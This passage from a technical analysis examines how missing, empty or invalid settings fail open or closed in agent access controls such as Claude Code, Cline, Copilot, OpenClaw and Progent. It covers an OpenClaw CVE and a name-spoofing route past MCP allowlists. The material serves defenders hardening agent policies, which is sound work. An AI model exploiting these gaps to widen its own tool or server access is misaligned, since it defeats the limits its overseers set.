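Denying on error helps only when an error occurs, and Redpanda requires administrators to prevent such errors by checking that a tag exists before reading its value. In its example of keeping contractors away from production agents, the `forbid` applies when an agent has an `env` tag and the tag's value is `prod`. If somebody forgets to tag a production agent, the condition is false and no error occurs, so a contractor with a matching `permit` can read the agent. Another example in the same documentation avoids this by forbidding access unless an agent has a tag that marks it as public. This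 blocks access to untagged agents, but it requires a tag on every agent that people should be able to read.

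## Which way each Claude Code managed setting fails

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It edits files, runs commands and connects to Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that give an agent tools. An organization can limit all of this with managed settings, a policy deployed to every developer's machine. According to Anthropic, managed settings override the developer's own settings, except in a few cases where a stricter value from the developer still applies.

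Cedar skips any policy that raises an error, whether the policy permits or forbids. In Claude Code, whether an invalid value fails open or closed depends on the setting.

### Missing and empty server lists

Suppose the shop's developers use Claude Code, and the shop wants them to connect only to its own order-lookup server. The setting `allowedMcpServers` is an allowlist of servers, and `deniedMcpServers` is a denylist. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* gives their meanings:

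| Setting | Missing | `[]` | With entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| `allowedMcpServers` | All servers allowed | No servers allowed, apart from the organization's own | Only matching servers allowed, apart from the organization's own |
| `deniedMcpServers` | No servers blocked | No servers blocked | Matching servers blocked |

The organization's own servers are those it supplies to developers through other managed settings or a separate file. Deleting the last entry from the allowlist blocks every server developers add themselves, while deleting the whole setting allows them all. Cline, another coding agent, has a similarly named setting that may not follow the same rules.

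The separate file `managed-mcp.json` works in much the same way. Developers can add any server if the file is missing, but almost no servers load if its server list is empty.

Removing an entry from the allowlist can also widen access. An entry identifies a server by its web address, its start command or its name. Developers choose the names, so Anthropic warns that a name is not a security control. For remote servers, a name counts only if the allowlist contains no web addresses. Suppose the list holds the order server's address and the name `github`. Claude Code then refuses a server called `github` at any other address. If an administrator removes the order server's address, the name starts to count, and a developer can connect to any remote server by calling it `github`.

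By default, developers can also extend the allowlist in their own settings. An administrator can prevent this by setting `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` to true, which makes Claude Code ignore every allowlist except the organization's. But Anthropic explains that if the organization has no allowlist, every server the denylist doesn't block will load, even with this setting on.

Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, corrects an example policy from the first edition that turned on `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` without supplying a list of servers. The corrected policy also turns on `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which locks the list of internet domains that commands can reach from the sandbox, a barrier that the operating system enforces. The policy lists no domains, and Soldani notes that sandboxed commands therefore can't reach the network at all. A missing list allows every server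 under `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` but no domain under `allowManagedDomainsOnly`.

### Invalid values

When a value fails validation, Claude Code first tries to save the valid parts. For example, it skips one malformed permission rule with a warning and keeps the others. If the value still fails, the result depends on the setting. The table gives a selection, based on the current documentation and on Soldani's handbook, which covers version 2.1.322 from November 2026:

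| Setting | What it controls | Effect of a wholly invalid value | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| `allowedMcpServers` | Servers that developers can add | Treated as an empty list | Closed |
| `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` | Whether to ignore developers' own permission rules | Treated as true | Closed |
| `forceLoginOrgUUID` | The organization that developers must sign in to | Nobody can sign in | Closed |
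| `allowedProviders` | Services through which a machine can reach Claude | Claude Code doesn't start | Closed |
| `deniedMcpServers` | Blocked servers | Blocks nothing | Open |
| `disableAllHooks` | Whether to turn off hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points | Hooks keep running | Open |
| `requiredMinimumVersion`, `requiredMaximumVersion` | Permitted versions of Claude Code | No version limit | Open |

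An invalid allowlist is safer than a missing one. If an administrator writes `"allowedMcpServers": "none"`, the value is text instead of a list, so Claude Code blocks every server that developers add. If the administrator leaves the setting out, Claude Code allows them all. Setting a lock such as `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` to null removes it, and setting an allowlist to null probably does the same.

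For most locks, Claude Code accepts the text `"true"` or `"false"` in place of the proper value and prompts the administrator to remove the quotation marks. It treats any other unreadable value as the restrictive one.

Permission rules work differently. If Claude Code can't read the list of denied actions, it also ignores the list of allowed ones, so that no grant applies without the restrictions written beside it. However, an unreadable deny list no longer blocks actions that Claude can take without an allow rule.

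Soldani advises administrators to use an allowlist for any control that must hold when somebody mistypes its value. This is good advice for MCP servers, but an allowlist doesn't help if it is missing or its setting name is misspelled. The advice also fails for two hook allowlists, because Claude Code combines them with entries from developers' own settings, and those entries still apply when the managed list is invalid. For models, Claude Code treats an invalid `availableModels` as an empty list, which leaves only the Default option.

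That last case can defeat the policy. Suppose the shop allows only Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models and sets `enforceAvailableModels` to true, so that Default must also be a model on the list. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, `enforceAvailableModels` has no effect when the list is missing or empty. If somebody mistypes the list and Claude Code treats the resulting empty list the same way, developers get the account's usual default, which may be a model the shop wanted to exclude.

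The effect of an invalid value can also depend on the Claude Code version. The first edition of Soldani's handbook set `strictKnownMarketplaces`, an allowlist of plugin sources, to `true` instead of a list. Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code treats this as an empty list and blocks every source, while earlier versions drop the setting and block none. Anthropic has made several other settings stricter since August. For example, before version 2.1.283, one invalid sandbox value could make Claude Code drop every sandbox setting except those for credentials.

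### Anthropic's reasons for failing open

Anthropic gives a reason for most of the settings that fail open. For `deniedMcpServers`, the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that denying every server would block servers that the policy never named. However, Anthropic accepts disruption from an invalid allowlist, which blocks even servers that the policy named.

The difference makes some sense, because an organization that writes only a denylist has chosen to allow most servers, and blocking all of them would be far from its intention. The argument is weaker when an organization has both lists, because Claude Code could then withhold the allowlist until somebody fixes the denylist. It already withholds the managed list of allowed internet domains if even one entry in the sandbox's list of denied domains is invalid. In `deniedMcpServers`, it instead removes the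 invalid entry and enforces the rest, so the server that the entry should have blocked can load.

For `disableAllHooks`, Anthropic's reason is that enforcing true would also turn off the organization's own hooks. Some hooks are safeguards, such as a script that records every file edit, so turning them all off is not clearly the safer choice. But this reason applies only if the organization has deployed hooks. It also doesn't explain why Claude Code drops the text `"true"`, since it accepts that text for other settings and the administrator almost certainly meant true.

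According to Anthropic, the version limits fail open so that a faulty policy can't stop Claude Code from starting. Judging by its name, `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` stops a session when the sandbox can't run. Claude Code also drops an invalid value for this setting, so that the error can't prevent sessions from starting across an organization.

Anthropic treats the risk of locking everyone out inconsistently, avoiding it for the version limits but accepting it for other settings. An invalid `allowedProviders` stops Claude Code from starting, and an invalid `forceLoginOrgUUID` stops everyone from signing in. Anthropic explains that a developer whose version is outside the permitted range can still run the commands for updating Claude Code and diagnosing problems, but updating wouldn't repair an invalid limit in the policy, so the risk is real for the version limits too.

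When Claude Code drops an invalid minimum version, other settings can weaken too. Version 2.1.282 was the first to treat an invalid `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` as true, which keeps developers' own permission rules from applying. Suppose the shop tries to require that version but mistypes the values of both settings. A developer can then start an older version, which drops the invalid `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` and applies the developer's own rules.

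### When the whole policy is missing or unusable

Managed settings can reach a machine in four ways. Claude Code can fetch them from a server, normally Anthropic's. An administrator can deliver them through the operating system's own policy store, usually with device-management software, or save them in a file called `managed-settings.json`. On Windows, they can also come from a part of the registry that the user can edit. The table shows what happens when the file or the server fails:

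| Situation | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The file doesn't exist | Starts without it |
| The file is empty | Treats it as `{}` and starts |
| The file is not valid JSON | Refuses to start |
| The operating system denies access to the file | Starts without the file's settings |
| Another error prevents reading, such as a disk fault | Exits |
| The fetch fails and there is no saved copy | Starts without the server's settings and warns interactive users |
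| The fetch fails and there is a saved copy | Uses most of the saved copy and warns interactive users |
| The fetch fails and `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` is true | Exits |

The results for the two reading errors assume that no other administrator-controlled source supplies a policy. The last three rows describe ordinary sign-ins. For some business accounts, Anthropic can require Claude Code to get settings from Anthropic's server before starting a session.

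Anthropic changed the rule for malformed files in September 2026. In August, its documentation stated that Claude Code ignored a file with invalid JSON and read the remaining sources as usual. According to both Soldani and the current documentation, Claude Code refuses to start if a file is malformed, even if another source supplies a valid policy.

Soldani dates the change to version 2.1.259. That version probably came out on September 2, because the changelog introduces another of its features on that date (Anthropic, 2026). The additions and changes listed for that day don't mention the refusal, so the exact version depends on Soldani's account. Developers on older versions can still start Claude Code with a malformed file, and none of the file's restrictions will apply.

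Refusing to start is safer because Claude Code can't tell which restrictions a malformed file was meant to contain. One misplaced comma can then stop work throughout the organization, which Anthropic wanted to avoid with the version limits, but somebody will notice the failure within minutes.

An empty file is more dangerous because Claude Code starts without the policy if a deployment tool creates the file but writes nothing to it. An empty value in the machine-level Windows registry stops Claude Code from starting, but a malformed value in the registry that users can edit never blocks a session.

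Denied access can also remove a policy by accident. An administrator might protect the file by making it readable only by the administrator account. Claude Code runs under the developer's account, so it can't read the file and starts without the policy's restrictions. Since version 2.1.285, the diagnostic commands record the failure, but nothing interrupts an interactive session. Anthropic's documentation doesn't explain why denied access fails open when a disk fault fails closed. A disk fault probably affects one machine, while wrong file permissions could affect every machine that received the file. Failing closed on denied access would therefore cause more disruption, but it would also reveal a much larger gap in enforcement.

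When settings come from a server, Claude Code can run briefly without their restrictions on a machine with no saved copy, even if nothing fails. If the developer signs in at startup, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the settings. Otherwise, or if the five seconds run out, the session opens while the fetch continues.

After a successful fetch, Claude Code saves a copy of the settings. If the server is unreachable in a later session, it applies that copy but holds back some values until the server confirms them. These include network proxies, login credentials and any MCP servers the organization supplies. This prevents a tampered copy from redirecting the connection that would correct it. If the server responds but nothing in its reply is valid, Claude Code normally keeps the previous copy and applies nothing from the reply.

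An administrator who doesn't want sessions to start on an old policy can set `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to true. Claude Code then waits for a fresh copy and exits if the fetch fails. But on a new machine, this setting is part of the policy that hasn't arrived yet, so the first launch can still fail open. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests also putting the setting in a settings file on the machine or in operating-system policy.

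The setting also doesn't affect sessions that never try to fetch. If a developer sets an environment variable that sends requests to another provider, Claude Code skips the fetch and starts without waiting. Anthropic describes server-managed settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". An organization that manages its developers' machines can instead deploy the policy on those machines and prevent developers from editing it.

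### How a second source can remove restrictions

An organization may deliver more than one policy to a machine, often because different teams manage the server and the devices. By default, Claude Code checks the server's settings, then the operating system's policy, then the file, then the registry that the user can edit, and uses the first source with at least one ordinary setting. It ignores most settings in the other sources, even those that the chosen source leaves out.

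Suppose the shop has this file on every machine:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(./customer-data/**)"],
    "allow": ["Edit(~/shop/**)"]
  },
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://orders.example.com/*" }
  ]
}
```

The server has no settings, so the whole file applies. Then a colleague who manages the server adds one line, to control how long Claude Code keeps old data:

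```json
{ "cleanupPeriodDays": 7 }
```

The server now has an ordinary setting, so Claude Code chooses it as the source. The server has no permission rules, so Claude Code no longer applies the rule that protects customer data. Nobody edited that rule or its file, and Claude Code doesn't warn anyone that it has skipped the file.

The MCP restriction still applies because `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` is an exception, which Claude Code reads from every source that administrators control. While this lock is on, Claude Code takes the allowlist from the highest-ranked of these sources that has one. Without the lock, it would ignore the file's allowlist, and developers could add any server. Anthropic introduced this exception in version 2.1.273, so older versions lose the MCP restriction as well. The other exceptions include `deniedMcpServers`, several sandbox locks and `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`.

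The shop could instead combine the sources by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to `"merge"`. The table compares the two methods for each part of the file:

| Part of the file | Default method | `"merge"` |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that denies reading customer data | Ignored | Applies |
| Rule that allows editing the shop's code | Ignored | Applies |
| MCP lock and allowlist | Apply | Apply |
| MCP allowlist, if the lock is missing | Ignored | Applies |

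The merge setting has to go in the server's settings, because Claude Code reads it only from the highest-ranked source in use. If the shop put it in the file, it would have no effect.

Merging restores missing restrictions, but it also adds grants, so a forgotten allow rule in an old file would become active again. Anthropic therefore recommends merging only if administrators control all the lower-ranked sources.

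Some allowlists don't combine even under `"merge"`. If the colleague later adds an `allowedMcpServers` list with only a logging server, that list replaces the one in the file, and the order server stops loading. Replacing the list prevents a lower-ranked source from widening it. A few settings still come only from the highest-ranked source, so if that source omits one, the setting doesn't apply even if the file contains it.

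### Checking the effective policy

An administrator can start by running `/status` on a developer's machine. The `Setting sources` line shows the source that Claude Code chose, or the sources it merged. The `Skipped sources` line, added in version 2.1.242, lists any that it found but didn't use. After the colleague's change, the shop's administrator would see the server under `Setting sources` and the file under `Skipped sources`.

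The command `claude doctor` lists each invalid policy entry with its source and setting, and reports whether the last fetch succeeded, failed or didn't take place. A developer can also run `/permissions` to see the active permission rules, which would show that the rule about customer data was missing.

These reports are most useful for settings that are present but invalid or overridden. A missing setting is not an error, so a lock without an allowlist may produce no warning. Developers won't necessarily report a policy that blocks too much either, because when it blocks a server that somebody has already set up, the server disappears from Claude Code's lists without an explanation.

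Trying something that the policy should forbid is a better test of an omission. The shop's administrator could run this command, using an address that isn't on the allowlist:

```text
claude mcp add --transport http test https://example.com/mcp
```

If the allowlist is in force, Claude Code refuses to add the test server and gives enterprise policy as the reason. If the lock is set without an allowlist, the command should succeed, and the administrator can then remove the test server and add the missing allowlist.

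## Tool and server lists in Copilot, Cline and OpenClaw

In Claude Code, an empty `allowedMcpServers` list blocks every server that developers add. Cline, another coding agent, has a setting whose name differs only in capitalization, `allowedMCPServers`, but an empty list blocks nothing. GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw and several kits for building agents have similar lists. Most impose no restriction when the list is missing, but the effect of an empty list varies.

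### Cline's list of servers

According to Cline's *MCP Server Controls*, `allowedMCPServers` has no effect if it is missing, undefined or empty. If it has entries, a developer's local MCP servers can connect only if their names match one of them. Removing the last entry therefore lifts the restriction.

To block all local servers, an administrator must set `mcpMarketplaceEnabled` to false. Cline's VS Code extension no longer has the marketplace this setting is named after, so an administrator may not realize what it does. Having a separate setting lets an empty list mean "not configured yet", but this only helps people who know the setting exists.

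Even a full list covers only local servers. Developers can add any remote server unless the administrator also sets `blockPersonalRemoteMCPServers` to true. Cline also identifies local servers by the names in each developer's configuration, so a developer could get an unapproved server past the list by naming it `github`. Anthropic warns about the same weakness in Claude Code.

### Custom agents in GitHub Copilot

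GitHub Copilot lets developers define custom agents in Markdown files with YAML settings at the top. Suppose the shop has an MCP server called `orders` that offers both `lookup_order` and `issue_refund`, and it wants an agent that only answers questions about orders:

```yaml
---
name: order-helper
description: Answers questions about orders
tools: ["orders/lookup_order"]
---
```

GitHub's *Custom agents configuration* gives the rules for `tools`. If the field is missing, the agent gets every available tool, so `order-helper` could also issue refunds. Writing `["*"]` has the same effect but makes the choice explicit. An empty list gives the agent no tools.

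"Every tool" includes the tools of every MCP server configured for the repository. If a colleague later adds a payments server, an agent without a `tools` field can use it, even though nobody has edited that agent's file.

Copilot ignores tool names it doesn't recognize, which GitHub intended so that one file can work in several products with different tools. If the shop misspells `lookup_order`, the list contains no valid name. GitHub doesn't describe this case separately, but a list enables only the tools it names, so the agent should get none, and the shop would soon notice. In a product that drops unknown names and then treats an empty list as allowing everything, the same typo would give the agent every tool.

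One of GitHub's own examples, a "testing specialist", omits the tool list and so gets every tool. The instruction to leave production code alone appears only in its prompt. A tool list couldn't fully enforce that instruction, because the agent needs to edit test files and the `edit` tool doesn't distinguish them from other files. But a list could exclude unrelated tools, such as `issue_refund`. GitHub repeats in its guide to creating these agents that omitting the list gives access to every tool.

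### Subagents and development kits

A Claude Code subagent is a helper that handles one task in a separate context. Its definition can contain an allowlist, `tools`, and a denylist, `disallowedTools`. According to Anthropic, a subagent with neither gets every tool available to subagents. A tool on both lists is denied. If no entry in `tools` matches a usable tool, Anthropic's documentation describes an error about an agent with zero tools, which makes a misspelled list easier to diagnose than in Copilot.

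If a subagent has memory turned on, Claude Code also gives it the tools for reading, writing and editing files, even if its allowlist omits them. A reviewer who sees only `tools: Read` could therefore wrongly assume that the subagent can't write files.

Claude Code also ignores the `hooks`, `mcpServers` and `permissionMode` fields when a subagent comes from a plugin. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives security as the reason. Ignoring these fields stops a plugin from using its subagent's definition to grant itself extra access, but it also removes a restriction if an ignored hook was a safeguard. Anthropic advises plugin authors to put hooks in a separate file, where they apply whenever the plugin is on.

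Kits for building agents have similar lists. In the Claude Agent SDK, a subagent without `tools` inherits every tool available to subagents, according to Anthropic. The Copilot SDK has one list for the whole session and another for each custom agent. Wullems (2026) explains in *GitHub Copilot SDK deep dive* that an agent gets every built-in tool if the developer leaves the session's `AvailableTools` unset, and none if it is an empty set. Wullems calls this explicit opt-in, which describes the empty set but not the unset one. GitHub documents that a custom agent gets all the session's tools if its own list is null or missing.

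Other systems give an agent no built-in tools by default. In the agent framework OMA, an agent with neither a tool list nor a preset has none, according to OMA's *Tool configuration*. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, groups its built-in tools into a toolset. Anthropic's *Tools* states that including the toolset turns on every tool in it.

The agent platform Qoder has a similar toolset but uses both meanings of an empty list. According to Qoder's documentation, these two settings give opposite results:

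```json
{ "tools": [] }
```

```json
{ "tools": [
    { "type": "agent_toolset_20260401", "enabled_tools": [] }
] }
```

The first gives the model no tools, and the second gives it every built-in tool. Kubernetes network policies have a pair that is just as easy to confuse, since `ingress: []` allows no incoming traffic and `ingress: [{}]` allows all of it.

An empty `tools` list can also change meaning when a file moves between programs. *Agent format*, by alxayo, describes a third-party program that runs the same kind of agent files as Copilot. If `tools` is empty, that program allows everything, whereas Copilot allows nothing. Someone who disabled an agent's tools with `tools: []` and tested the file in Copilot would see the restriction work, but lose it when they ran the file in the other program.

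An agent with no tool list may still need permission to act. GitHub's *Allowing tools* distinguishes the tools a model can see from those it has permission to use, and Claude Code checks a subagent's calls against the user's permission rules. These checks limit the harm from a missing list unless the developer has turned them off. GitHub's sample code for the Copilot SDK approves every request automatically, so a developer who copies it and deletes the `tools` line has removed both the tool list and the permission check.

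### An allowlist in a test suite

Some teams check an agent's behavior before release, and an empty list can weaken those checks too. Gupta (2026), in *AgentTrustCI*, describes a Java framework that compares recorded agent runs with a set of expectations. Its test for tools amounts to:

fail if A ≠ ∅ and t ∉ A

where A is the allowlist and t is the tool the agent called. If A is empty, any tool passes unless it is on the denylist. If the shop's test case for `order-helper` lost its allowlist, a run that issued a refund could pass the check on tools.

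Similarly, the framework compares a parameter with its permitted values only if the parameter has a value. A refund to `acct-950` would fail a rule that lists the two approved accounts, but a refund with a null or missing recipient would pass unless the rule also marks the recipient as required. If the list of expected steps is empty, the framework doesn't compare the agent's steps with it.

These defaults are convenient for test writers. Gupta leaves the expected steps empty in some cases so that only the tool check can fail. The framework classified all 55 synthetic cases correctly, including 30 with deliberate faults, but none of the faults was a missing or emptied expectation. So the result doesn't show whether the framework would catch a mistake in the test cases themselves.

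### OpenClaw's lists compared with the others

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps. It doesn't treat all empty lists the same way. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* explains that a tool allowlist blocks unlisted tools only if it isn't empty. According to *Access control and allowlists*, an empty allowlist for a chat channel leaves the agent's commands "effectively open" there. But on Tlon, one of the supported chat apps, an empty list of people who may send direct messages admits only the owner.

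On Discord, the agent works in every channel it can see if a server's settings contain no list of channels. Adding one channel blocks the rest. According to OpenClaw's *Access control*, this surprises people who add a channel only to give it special settings and then find that the agent has stopped responding in the others. Deleting the list opens every channel again.

The table compares the main lists. "All" means that this list imposes no restriction, although other settings may.

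| List | Missing | `[]` |
|---|---|---|
| Cline, `allowedMCPServers` | All local servers | All local servers |
| Copilot custom agent, `tools` | All | None |
| Copilot SDK session, `AvailableTools` | All built-in tools | None |
| Copilot SDK custom agent, `tools` | All | Not stated |
| Claude Code and Claude Agent SDK subagent, `tools` | All available to subagents | Not stated |
| alxayo's runner, `tools` | All | All |
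| Qoder, `tools` | None | None |
| Qoder, `enabled_tools` | All built-in tools | All built-in tools |
| OMA, `tools`, with no preset | No built-in tools | No built-in tools |
| OpenClaw, `tools.allow` | All | All |
| OpenClaw on Tlon, `dmAllowlist` in the settings store | The list in the configuration file | Nobody except the owner |
| AgentTrustCI, allowed tools | Not stated | All |

### How OpenClaw restored access that its owner had revoked

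OpenClaw keeps its Tlon allowlist in both a configuration file and a settings store on the agent's Tlon account. According to OpenClaw's *Tlon*, OpenClaw copies the file's settings into the store on the first run and then reads them from the store, so the owner can change them without a restart. It still uses the file for any value not written to the store.

Suppose the shop's owner lets two contractors message the agent, and both names are in the file. When their contracts end, the owner sets the list in the store to `[]` but doesn't edit the file. The agent should now ignore both contractors. Before version 2026.3.22, OpenClaw treated the empty list as if the owner had never set it, so it could fall back to the file's list and accept messages from both again.

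The owner would get little warning. When a message comes from someone who isn't on the list, OpenClaw normally sends the owner an approval request, or drops and logs the message if there is no owner account. It would do neither for the contractors, because their names would be on the restored list.

Peng Zhou reported the flaw, which became CVE-2026-35649 (a CVE number identifies a publicly known vulnerability). OSV's *CVE-2026-35649* (2026) lists every release before 2026.3.22, back to 0.1.0, as affected. The record doesn't identify the version that introduced the flaw, so this range doesn't establish how old the flaw is.

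The flaw's severity ratings range from low to medium. The maintainers' advisory, which appears in GCVE's *GHSA-PW7H-9G6P-C378* (2026), rates it low, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-30540* (2026) lists a score of 2.3 out of 10. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.22* rates it medium, at 6.3. Both scores use CVSS version 4, and their inputs differ only in the privileges an attacker needs beforehand, which are low in the advisory and none in VulnCheck's rating.

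Scores under the older CVSS 3.1 differ for the same reason. GitLab's *GHSA-pw7h-9g6p-c378* (2026) gives 5.4 and MITRE's *CVE-2026-35649* gives 6.5. VulnCheck's assumption fits a contractor who should have no access left. The advisory's assumption fits the fact that only people on the old list get back in, so a stranger gains nothing. Neither score accounts for what the agent can do once somebody reaches it, which could range from reading order records to paying refunds.

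Version 2026.3.22 fixed this by making OpenClaw follow an explicit empty list instead of looking for another list. The maintainers also added a regression test for explicit empty allowlists, to catch the bug if it returns. A test with names in the list, or with no list at all, would have passed even before the fix.

The first fix didn't cover a migration step that ran when OpenClaw started, which still treated empty lists in the store as missing and could refill them from the file. OSV's *GHSA-3pm9-5j7m-59vc* (2026) describes this as a separate, low-severity flaw in versions up to 2026.3.28. An owner who had installed the first fix and emptied the list could therefore see the restriction work, then lose it at the next restart. Version 2026.3.31 corrected the migration. Each place that reads, copies or merges a list has to handle the empty case, so testing one doesn't cover the others.

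OpenClaw's documentation was also wrong about `dmAllowlist`. It said that an empty list allows all direct messages, until OpenClaw (2026) corrected it to say that an empty list allows none. An owner who relied on the old description wouldn't have used an empty list to revoke access.

OpenClaw intentionally treats an empty list as unset for another setting, the list of permitted web addresses. Its *docs(gateway): clarify URL allowlist semantics* explains this behavior and says that an administrator who wants to block all addresses should set `allowUrl` to false. The maintainers added a regression test for this too, so OpenClaw's tests protect opposite meanings of an empty list in two parts of the product. Treating `[]` as unset was a vulnerability on Tlon because the owner had good reason to expect it to mean "no one".

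### How software loses the difference

OpenClaw lost the distinction between a missing list and an empty one when it combined two sources. Programs can also lose that distinction when they check a list, save it or send it to another program.

GitHub's sample code for the Copilot SDK shows how easily an empty list can be treated as a missing one. It includes a program, written in several languages, that prints the tools of each agent it starts. The TypeScript version uses `??` to print "all" when the list is null or missing. The Python version uses `or`, which also replaces an empty list, so it prints "all" for an agent that has no tools. The error affects only the printed message, but an administrator who relied on that message would misunderstand the effective policy.

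These three lines make the mistake where it does affect access:

```text
Python:      tools = store.get("tools") or file["tools"]
JavaScript:  if (tools?.length && !tools.includes(name)) refuse();
Go:          Tools []string `json:"tools,omitempty"`
```

These three avoid it:

```text
Python:      tools = store["tools"] if "tools" in store else file["tools"]
JavaScript:  if (!tools?.includes(name)) refuse();
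Go:          Tools []string `json:"tools,omitzero"`
```

The faulty Python line treats an empty list in the store as missing and replaces it with the value from the file. The corrected line uses the file only if the key is missing from the store. If the store has a null for that key, the corrected line passes it on, so the next check has to reject it.

The faulty JavaScript line skips the check if the list has no entries. OpenClaw's Tlon plugin is written in TypeScript, where an empty array also counts as true, so its bug probably came from a similar test of the list's length. The corrected version refuses the call if the list is empty, null or missing. If a missing list should mean "all" in a product, the code needs a separate test for that case.

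The Go lines control how a program saves the list. As in the refund policy, `omitempty` drops an empty list from the file. `omitzero`, added in Go 1.24 in 2025, drops only a nil list, Go's equivalent of a missing one, and writes an empty list as `[]`. But if the program starts with a nil list and adds each tool the administrator wants to keep, the list stays nil when there are none to keep, and `omitzero` drops it.

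Protocol Buffers, Google's format for sending structured data between programs, can't represent the difference at all in an ordinary list. A list field, which the format calls "repeated", has no record of whether the sender set it. A sender that empties the list transmits exactly the same bytes as one that never mentions it, so no care on the receiving side can recover the intention. The usual solution is to put the list inside a message of its own:

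```proto
message ToolList { repeated string names = 1; }

message AgentPolicy {
  ToolList allowed_tools = 1;
}
```

The format records whether a message field is present. An empty `ToolList` takes up two bytes here and a missing one takes up none, so the receiver can tell them apart.

In YAML, commenting out a list's only entry turns the list into a null. Suppose the shop's developer temporarily disables the only tool of `order-helper` this way:

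```yaml
tools:
  # - orders/lookup_order
```

GitHub documents null as meaning "all tools" in the Copilot SDK, so a program that reads this file and passes the null to the SDK would give the agent every tool.

A program that writes the file can cause the same problem. Copilot and Claude Code both accept tool names as comma-separated text, which a script might produce by joining a list of names. If the list is empty, the script writes `tools:` with nothing after it, which YAML reads as null. Writing `tools: []` avoids the null, but it only helps if the program reading the file treats an empty list as "none".

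### Unlabelled tools in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol has a safer approach to missing information. An MCP server can attach annotations to each tool, which describe how the tool behaves so that the agent's software can decide, for example, when to ask the user for confirmation. The March 2025 version of the protocol's specification introduced four true/false annotations, and the November 2025 version kept the same defaults:

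| Annotation | What it means when true | If missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside systems, such as the web | True |

If the shop's server offers `issue_refund` without annotations, the agent's software should assume that the tool changes things, may be destructive, isn't safe to repeat and may reach outside systems. Those assumptions are too cautious for `lookup_order`, so the user may get unnecessary approval requests until the shop labels that tool read-only.

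Dropping empty fields when saving can also damage an allowlist, but with these defaults it can't make a tool look safer. If a Go program uses `omitempty` for an ordinary true/false field, it drops false and keeps true. Dropping a false `destructiveHint` or `openWorldHint` makes the tool look more dangerous than it is, which can cause an unnecessary prompt. Dropping either of the other two hints when it is false changes nothing, because false is already the default.

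The software that reads the annotations has to apply the defaults correctly, though. In JavaScript, `if (tool.annotations?.destructiveHint) ask()` doesn't ask about an unlabelled tool, because a missing value counts as false. The specification's default is true, so the condition needs to be `tool.annotations?.destructiveHint !== false`.

Annotations are also only claims by the server, and a malicious server can label a destructive tool as read-only. Under the specification, clients should therefore not base decisions about tool use on annotations from servers they don't trust. The defaults protect against forgotten labels but not false ones, because they apply only when an annotation is missing.

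## Unlisted tools and absent arguments in languages built for agents

A list of tools can block `issue_refund` completely, but it can't control who receives the refunds. Several policy languages for agents can, because their rules test a call's arguments as well as the tool's name. Most of them refuse a tool that no rule mentions, as AgentCore does. They differ more in how they handle arguments, and one forgotten condition can still let an agent pay anyone.

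### How Progent checks a call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a policy engine that sits between an agent and its tools. Its main purpose is to stop indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under a list of conditions. In simplified notation, the shop's policy is:

```text
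allow lookup_order when { }
allow issue_refund when {
  amount <= 1000,
  recipient in ["acct-104", "acct-221"]
}
```

When the agent calls a tool, Progent selects the rules for that tool and tests the forbid rules before the allow rules. The first rule whose conditions are all true decides the call. If there is no such rule, Progent blocks the call. This default is built into the engine, and the policy language has no field for changing it.

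Progent therefore blocks `cancel_order`, which has no rule, and the 900-dollar refund to `acct-950`, which fails the recipient condition. If the author forgets that condition, Progent checks only the amount, and the agent can refund any account. An author can use Progent's "any value" wildcard to show that an argument is deliberately unrestricted, but leaving the condition out has the same effect.

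It is less clear what happens when the agent leaves the recipient out of the call. Progent's formal definition gives every argument a value, so it doesn't cover this case. The implementation uses JSON Schema, where a constraint on a property normally passes if the property is absent, unless the schema marks it as required. If Progent's rules work this way, a call with no recipient satisfies the allow rule, and the tool might then pay a stored account.

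A rule can also have a fallback, which is what Progent does instead of running a blocked call. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message that tells the agent to try something else. In the published algorithm, Progent uses a rule's own fallback only if that rule forbids the call. A call blocked for failing an allow rule's conditions gets the general default, normally the error message. If the shop wants a person to review refunds over 1,000 dollars, it should write a rule that forbids those refunds and has "ask the user" as its fallback.

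### When one policy leaves the decision to another

Progent can combine a generic policy, which an organization writes by hand, with a separate policy for each task. It checks the generic policy first and uses the task's policy only if no generic rule matches. A rule missing from the generic policy therefore doesn't by itself block the call.

Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy never allows more than the generic policy does. Their algorithm doesn't guarantee this. Let A(P) be the calls that policy P allows and N(P) the calls that none of its rules match. For a generic policy G and a task policy T, the algorithm allows

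A(G) ∪ (N(G) ∩ A(T))

This set contains everything in A(G), and usually more. For example, if the shop's generic policy allows only order lookups and the task policy allows refunds to anyone, the agent can refund anyone. The algorithm does guarantee that a task policy can't allow a call that a generic rule forbids. The shop therefore needs a generic rule that forbids refunds to unapproved accounts, even though the generic policy on its own would block them.

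The order matters for permissions too. If a generic rule allows all refunds, Progent never reaches a task rule that forbids some of them.

### Languages that require an entry for each field

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, which requires the policy to classify every field of a tool call. A protected field, such as a refund's recipient, can change what the call does, while an opaque field, such as a comment, only carries text. CXI rejects a call if it contains an unknown or unclassified field, or if it lacks a field that the check refers to. Forgetting to classify `recipient` would therefore stop all refunds.

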